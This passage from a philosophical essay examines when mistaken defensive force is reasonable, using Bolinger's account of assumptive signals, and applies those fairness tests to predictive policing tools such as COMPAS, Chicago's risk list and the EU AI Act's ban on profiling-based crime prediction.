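Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, develops this idea into a general account of reasonable mistakes, this time starting from fact-relative rights. She compares two cases. In Stalker, Alex follows Dahlia at night, stops when she stops, and rushes at her in an alley. Dahlia tasers him, but he only meant to scare her. In Testimony, an extraordinarily reliable source tells Dignitary that Alishan is an assassin. Dignitary tasers him when he comes over to shake hands, but the source was wrong. Most people think that Dignitary wrongs Alishan but Dahlia does not wrong Alex. The strength of the evidence cannot explain this, since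 Dignitary's may be just as strong as Dahlia's.

Bolinger's explanation is about fairness. If everyone relies on private judgment, people who are quick to use force make themselves safer at others' expense, while careful people bear more danger. The danger is greatest for members of groups that the quick ones already suspect. A community can share the risk more fairly by agreeing on certain behaviors that permit others to assume a threat, which she calls assumptive signals. Defender may rely on such a signal only if she has made a reasonable effort to get better evidence and has nothing that undermines it. The signal must also meet two conditions:

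- **Publicity:** everyone in the community knows that the behavior makes a person vulnerable to defensive force.
- **Burdens:** every member of the community can typically avoid the behavior without undue cost.

Unlike Alishan, Alex sent a signal, and he could easily have avoided it. Bolinger's ATM case adapts Armour's story of the man in the lobby. A Black man cannot avoid looking Black, and he cannot use an ATM without reaching for his wallet. Staying away from the ATMs in his neighborhood would shut him out of places that others use freely. A hoodie also fails the burdens condition, because people should not have to give up a harmless culture to be safe. The woman at the ATM may be rational to fear the man, but she wrongs him if she acts on that fear.

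This account removes the difference between Alan and the stranger outside G. Following a woman for several streets at night may well be an assumptive signal, since anyone can slow down or take another route. If so, it counts equally against both of them. But if the community reads following as a threat only when a man does it, his sex still helps determine what he may safely do. Bolinger would have to reply that taking another route is a small enough burden to ask of men.

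The legal theorist Kimberly Ferzan reaches similar verdicts by appealing to culpability. In one of her cases, which Page discusses, a robber points an unloaded gun at a store clerk and threatens to murder him. Ferzan argues that the robber forfeits his right against defensive force, much as someone who makes an insincere promise is still bound by it. But as Bolinger interprets her, a person must at least be aware of the risk that others will take him for an attacker to forfeit that right. Bolinger thinks people who are merely careless forfeit it too. Her example is a man who hurries after a woman in a parking garage because his car is parked just past hers. She argues that people can respond only to what they can see. The woman in her example uses a taser, and the verdict would be much harder to accept if she used a gun.

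Page applies the account to police officers, who may have to decide whether someone moving a hand toward his waistband is reaching for a weapon. Such movements are often too slight or involuntary to serve as signals. But Page argues that an armed robber who has just shot a bank teller has lost his claim to equal treatment with innocent people when the police decide who should bear the risk. A man outside a shop who reaches for his phone to turn down his music has done nothing to lose that claim, so Page thinks the case for letting officers shoot in situations like his is extremely weak.

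Jørgensen (2025), in *Rewriting rights*, extends the theory of signals from self-defense to consent, where people also have to guess whether someone has changed what they owe him. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' project summary, *Rewriting Rights*, the book's central claim is that it is unjust to decide whether a mistake was reasonable by evaluating individuals one at a time. On this view, what people owe each other depends on the norms that best coordinate everyone trying to avoid making or suffering such mistakes.

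### Crossing the street

The 2019 paper deals only with serious injury and death, so it does not cover whether Defender may cross the street because the person behind her is a man. Bolinger's 2018 article suggests an answer by distinguishing a credence from what she calls acceptance, which is treating a question as closed and acting as if one were certain. The woman at the Cosmos Club accepted that Franklin was an attendant. In another version of the case, a bored guest who knows that all attendants wear nameplates takes him for an attendant and walks over to order a drink. Bolinger thinks this guest does nothing wrong, because she will discover her mistake before she speaks.

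Defender can cross the street without accepting that Alan is dangerous. She may think he is almost certainly harmless, and crossing does not stop her from changing her mind. But if many women cross when they see him, he suffers the kind of repeated slight that made the mistake about Franklin matter.

If the risk of a violent encounter is roughly six in a million, as estimated earlier, and crossing the street always prevents an attack, then crossing is worthwhile only if the slight to an innocent man is less than about six millionths as bad as the attack. That may be true of an attack that could kill her. On the same assumptions, the risk from a random woman is about 1.5 in a million. A person who worries about risks this small could cross whenever anyone walks close behind her at night, and then no group would bear the slight alone.

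Some philosophers, including Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, argue that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. If so, Defender might wrong Alan by believing he is dangerous, even if she stays on the same side of the street. Bolinger thinks beliefs probably can wrong people, but she does not rely on that claim. Lippert-Rasmussen (2026) replies in *Are Stereotypers Wronged When Stereotyped* that if people have rights against such beliefs, they can also waive or forfeit them. Perhaps Alan has no complaint against Defender if he makes the same assumption about other men who walk behind women at night. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that a structural injustice may remain even when no individual believer wrongs anyone.

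## Applying the tests to software that predicts threats

So far Defender has judged Alan by eye, but she might instead rely on software to assess him. In the 2019 paper, Bolinger remarks only in passing that programs designed to predict behavior might help people base their expectations on demographic statistics. But her tests also apply to a risk score, which can be much stronger evidence than a crime statistic.

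### A very accurate alarm

A hypothetical camera system sounds an alarm when it classifies a passer-by as about to attack. It detects 99% of real attackers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless people. If one passer-by in 100,000 is a real threat, ten million people will include 100 threats, and the system will flag 99 of them. It will also flag about 100,000 harmless people, so about one alarm in 1,000 will be correct.

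The alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99, compared with 1.6 for learning that a stranger is male, but the probability of an attack is still about 0.1%. For the alarm alone to bring Defender to the 83% threshold, the system could wrongly flag only about two in every million harmless people.

The revised objection, in which the statistic only has to bring the probability up to the threshold when combined with other evidence, becomes harder to answer. Suppose Alan's quick walk toward Defender makes an attack 5% likely. If the alarm is independent of what she has seen, it raises the probability to 84%, which is above the threshold.

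### What a score measures

Whether the alarm is independent depends on what the software measured. A developer with enough data can avoid the double counting that Bolinger warns about, but someone reading the result can still count the same evidence twice. If the system flagged Alan only because he was walking quickly toward Defender, she learns little from the alarm. She cannot correct for the overlap without knowing what set off the alarm.

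The law professor Elizabeth Joh describes a related "handoff problem" in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025). Officers and agencies differ in what they do with a prediction. For example, an officer might keep returning to an area because he remembers the software's earlier forecasts for it, even without a new one.

Scores can also measure the wrong thing. In 2012 the Chicago police began a Strategic Subject List, which rated residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of being a "party to violence". According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, that party could be either the shooter or the victim, so a high score did not show which one a person was likely to be. Police visited and warned one resident, Robert McDaniel, because the software had flagged him, although he had only a limited criminal record. The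 research organization RAND evaluated the first version and found that it did not reduce gun violence. People on the list were no less likely to be shot, and they were more likely to be arrested.

Upturn's *Predictive Policing Isn't About the Future* reports that age was the most important factor in a person's score. People don't choose their age, so on Bolinger's view it cannot help determine whether they keep a right.

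Forecasts can also distort the police records they rely on. If police send officers to a neighborhood because of a forecast, they record more stops and arrests there, and those records can raise the next forecast.

### The same mistakes everywhere

Patterned risk can be worse with software than with a popular rule of thumb. Suppose a million harmless people each walk past 100 of the cameras in the earlier example, and the cameras produce a million false alarms. If the errors are random, each person sets off about one. But if every camera runs the same software, and the software reacts to lasting features such as build or gait, the same 10,000 people could each set off all 100 cameras, even though the system's accuracy is the same.

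Software also removes the difficulty that any one defender contributes only a small share of the burden. A city that installs the same system everywhere chooses the whole pattern and can be held responsible for all of it.

### A fair share of the law's burdens

Bolinger, now writing as Jorgensen, later took up the questions about institutions that she had set aside in 2019. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen 2021), she asks whether predicting what one person will do from what similar people have done violates that person's right to be treated as an individual. She sets aside biased error rates and poor data because those are mostly problems with using algorithms badly, and even a tool without them makes predictions this way.

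Charles Shonubi's case shows what courts have meant by that right. A court convicted him of smuggling heroin into the United States eight times, but it knew only how much he was carrying when officers caught him. It multiplied that amount by eight to set his sentence. After he appealed, prosecutors offered statistics on drug seizures at the same airport. Judge Newman sent the case back again because the figures described drug trafficking in general, not Shonubi.

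The right cannot simply be a right to a personalized decision, because a large database can be used to tailor decisions finely. Another possibility, which draws on the legal philosopher Antony Duff, is that the state must presume people obey the law until their own conduct shows otherwise. Jorgensen accepts this duty, but it does not explain what could be wrong with using a risk score to sentence someone who is already guilty.

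She proposes that the right is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of public law. The state must be able to justify its procedures to each person subject to them, and crimes by some members of a group do not weaken the claims of the others. A factor that the state uses to predict crime must therefore meet three conditions:

- **Control:** people must be able to decide whether the factor applies to them. This excludes race, sex and age, and also circumstances that law-abiding people have little real chance of escaping, such as a poor education or a home in a high-crime neighborhood.
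- **Transparency:** people must be able to learn which factors count and roughly how, so that they can avoid them or campaign against their use.
- **Burdens:** if the factor imposes extra burdens that people cannot avoid, benefits to those same people must outweigh the burdens.

The first two resemble her conditions on assumptive signals, which must be avoidable and publicly known. The third goes further and rules out justifying repeated searches of one man's car on the grounds that crime has fallen for everyone else in the city.

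### Secrecy and gaming

Police may object that if the list of factors is published, criminals will avoid those factors and keep committing crimes. Jorgensen replies that this is a problem only if the factor is weakly connected to the crime, people can easily change it, and doing so leaves their real risk the same. Law schools openly rely on the LSAT, an admissions test, but applicants who practice for it also become better at the reasoning that law school requires.

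Bolinger also thinks publicity can help when a rule relies on a factor strongly connected to crime. For example, bombers use ammonium nitrate fertilizer, so a public rule about buying it in large quantities discourages preparation for bombings and lets innocent buyers avoid or challenge the rule. When the connection is weak, she thinks the state cannot justify secretly imposing such serious burdens.

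The fertilizer example is weaker than it looks, because a bomb-maker who learns that large purchases attract attention can easily make many small ones and be just as dangerous. Jorgensen allows a few exceptions to her rule against secrecy, and this may have to be one.

### Opacity and the record of COMPAS

Another objection is that some algorithms are too complex for anyone to explain. Jorgensen answered in 2021 that complex models had no clear advantage in predicting arrests. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that courts in several states used in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It used up to 137 facts about a person to predict whether police would arrest him again within two years. In the company's own evaluation, COMPAS was 68% accurate.

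Julia Angwin and colleagues checked COMPAS's predictions for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Only 20% of those it rated as highly likely to be arrested for a violent crime were later arrested for one. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it had wrongly rated 40.4% of the Black defendants as risks, compared with 25.4% of the white ones. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid later found that untrained people who were given seven facts about each defendant made slightly more accurate predictions than COMPAS. A rule that used only age and the number of earlier convictions also did better than COMPAS.

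A probability of 20% over two years is far below the 83% that Defender needs at a single moment. But the figures describe an old program and arrests from more than a decade ago. They cannot show that a complex model will never predict better than a simple one, and if a complex model does, this reply to the opacity objection fails.

Jorgensen has another argument that does not depend on accuracy. Machine learning finds unexpected correlations in old data, so behavior that seemed harmless at the time can later count against people. They could not have known to avoid it, because nobody had yet noticed that it was a warning sign.

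According to Laperruque's *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (2026), the US Border Patrol already uses software that scans records from license plate readers, labels some driving patterns suspicious and flags the vehicles for police to pull over. In an account he cites, an officer who claimed to be from the FBI stopped a woman on a road trip through several states in September 2025 and said that her driving pattern had been flagged as suspicious. Drivers can usually choose their routes, so the system may satisfy the control condition, but it fails the transparency condition if they cannot find out which routes will get them stopped.

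### Street crime and fraud

Jorgensen doubts that tools for predicting street crime can meet her conditions. Many of the strongest predictors are signs of disadvantage, such as unemployment, low income, insecure housing and earlier contact with the police. Removing them may leave the tools with little predictive power. She also thinks predicting any one theft has little value compared with the harm to a person the software wrongly flags.

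She considers white-collar crime a more promising target for predictive software. She thinks fraud and wage theft are easier to predict, and each offense tends to have more victims. The people who come under suspicion are usually well off, so extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance to them. They are also less likely to belong to a group that already bears more than its share of the law's burdens.

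Her argument is weakest for the kind of crime Defender fears. Compensation can make up for a stolen car but not for a death, so for homicide she relies on the claim that it is hard to predict better than chance. If software improved enough to make that claim false, her argument would have to rest mostly on the control condition. She would have to say that police may not act against a man on an accurate warning if the warning depends on his age or address. She gives people's fair chance to avoid the police priority over administrative efficiency, but preventing a killing matters much more than efficiency.

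One solution is to change what happens after the warning. In focused deterrence, police and community groups identify the people most at risk of involvement in violence, warn them directly and offer them social services. The R Street Institute cites a review of two dozen evaluations that found most such programs reduced violence. A person who receives useful help gets something in return for the attention, as the burdens condition requires.

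Deputies from the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, repeatedly visited people an algorithm had flagged, including minors, often at night. Former deputies described orders to pressure them until they moved away or sued. In 2024 the office agreed to pay four residents $105,000, admitted that it had violated residents' constitutional rights and ended the program permanently.

### Better than an officer's guess?

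The best case for risk scores comes from comparing them with the judgments they would replace. An officer's hunch may also depend on race and neighborhood, but researchers can't run it on thousands of past cases to measure its errors, as they can with a score. They can also compare a score's errors across groups and correct it. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*, argues that technology can make policing, prosecutions and jails both fairer and more effective. If a tested score would lead to fewer wrongful stops in every group, refusing to use it leaves innocent people worse off.

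Jorgensen concedes that scores might bring some progress, though she thinks this would reflect how distorted unaided decisions are more than how fair the tools are. Her more specific warning is that the most natural instruction for using the scores treats a high score as sufficient but not necessary for an adverse decision. An officer may then stop someone because of a high score, or because of his own hunch when the score is low. The score therefore adds its own errors to his without restraining his bias.

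Suppose, for example, that an officer working alone wrongly stops 5% of innocent people in one group and 2% in another, while the software wrongly flags 4% and 2%. The software is fairer than the officer, but assuming their errors are independent, the rates of wrongful stops rise to 8.8% and 4% if either the officer's suspicion or the software's flag is enough for a stop. If a stop requires both, the rates fall to 0.2% and 0.04%. Requiring both misses more real offenders, but it best fits the argument for using scores to control bias.

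Jorgensen is also wary of using scores only for leniency, for instance to release low-risk defendants without bail. The benefits would go mainly to people without the usual signs of disadvantage. Once only marginalized people faced the worst treatment, she argues, there would be less political pressure to help them, so a partial reform may be worse than none. This argument is in tension with her own standard, since a man who stays in jail because his release might weaken support for a larger reform can reasonably ask how anyone could justify that to him.

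### Predicting places

The 2021 article sets aside software that predicts where crimes will happen. Jørgensen's later paper "Protect, Serve, Predict?", which appeared online in September 2025, turns to the allocation of police attention. The podcast Philosophically Speaking describes her interview about the paper as explaining why using big data for this purpose is morally questionable. She presented the work at conferences with a subtitle about whether predictive hotspot policing can be justified, including at a 2024 workshop on rescue and defensive harm that Quong organized.

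The conditions in the 2021 article suggest a difficulty for forecasts about places. A forecast for a street doesn't score individual residents, but everyone who lives there may face more police attention, and many cannot afford to move. At the National Academies workshop, law professor Rashida Richardson argued that because of racial segregation, data about places also contain information about race. Predictions about a neighborhood can therefore repeat the bias that critics find in predictions about people.

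There are other possible responses besides extra patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, a public safety group used maps to show residents that gun violence was concentrated around small grocery stores. Residents interviewed the owners and customers, and the project then installed lighting in the neighborhood. Some violent crimes became less common. Installing lighting puts no one under suspicion, and the people who live nearby share in the benefit.

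### Current use and rules

The R Street Institute reports that police have largely given up separate prediction programs. Chicago ended its list in 2019 after the city's inspector general criticized the list's unreliable scores and use of arrests that never led to convictions. But prediction has moved into larger systems that combine cameras, facial recognition and police databases. Vendors sell this prediction as "data fusion" or "real-time intelligence". Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quotes a 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units analyze Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police. Officers then pull over drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime.

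European law is stricter. Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans systems that assess or predict an individual's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The law firm Freshfields says the aim is to ensure that people are judged on their actual behavior. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and the European Commission has issued non-binding guidelines on it. The ban became enforceable that August, but about a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement.

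The ban does not cover all crime forecasting, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The word "solely" limits it to predictions based entirely on a profile, which is the case the simple objection about statistics addresses. The wording gives much less protection when a profile adds a few points to other evidence, which is closer to the case the revised objection addresses.

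American law leaves a similar gap. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone, which courts judge by the totality of the circumstances, but the Supreme Court has declined to say how probable wrongdoing must be. Joh expects courts to treat a prediction as one more circumstance, alongside tips and an officer's own observations. If they do, police could be allowed to stop one of two people behaving the same way because of that person's score, even if the score could never justify a stop by itself.
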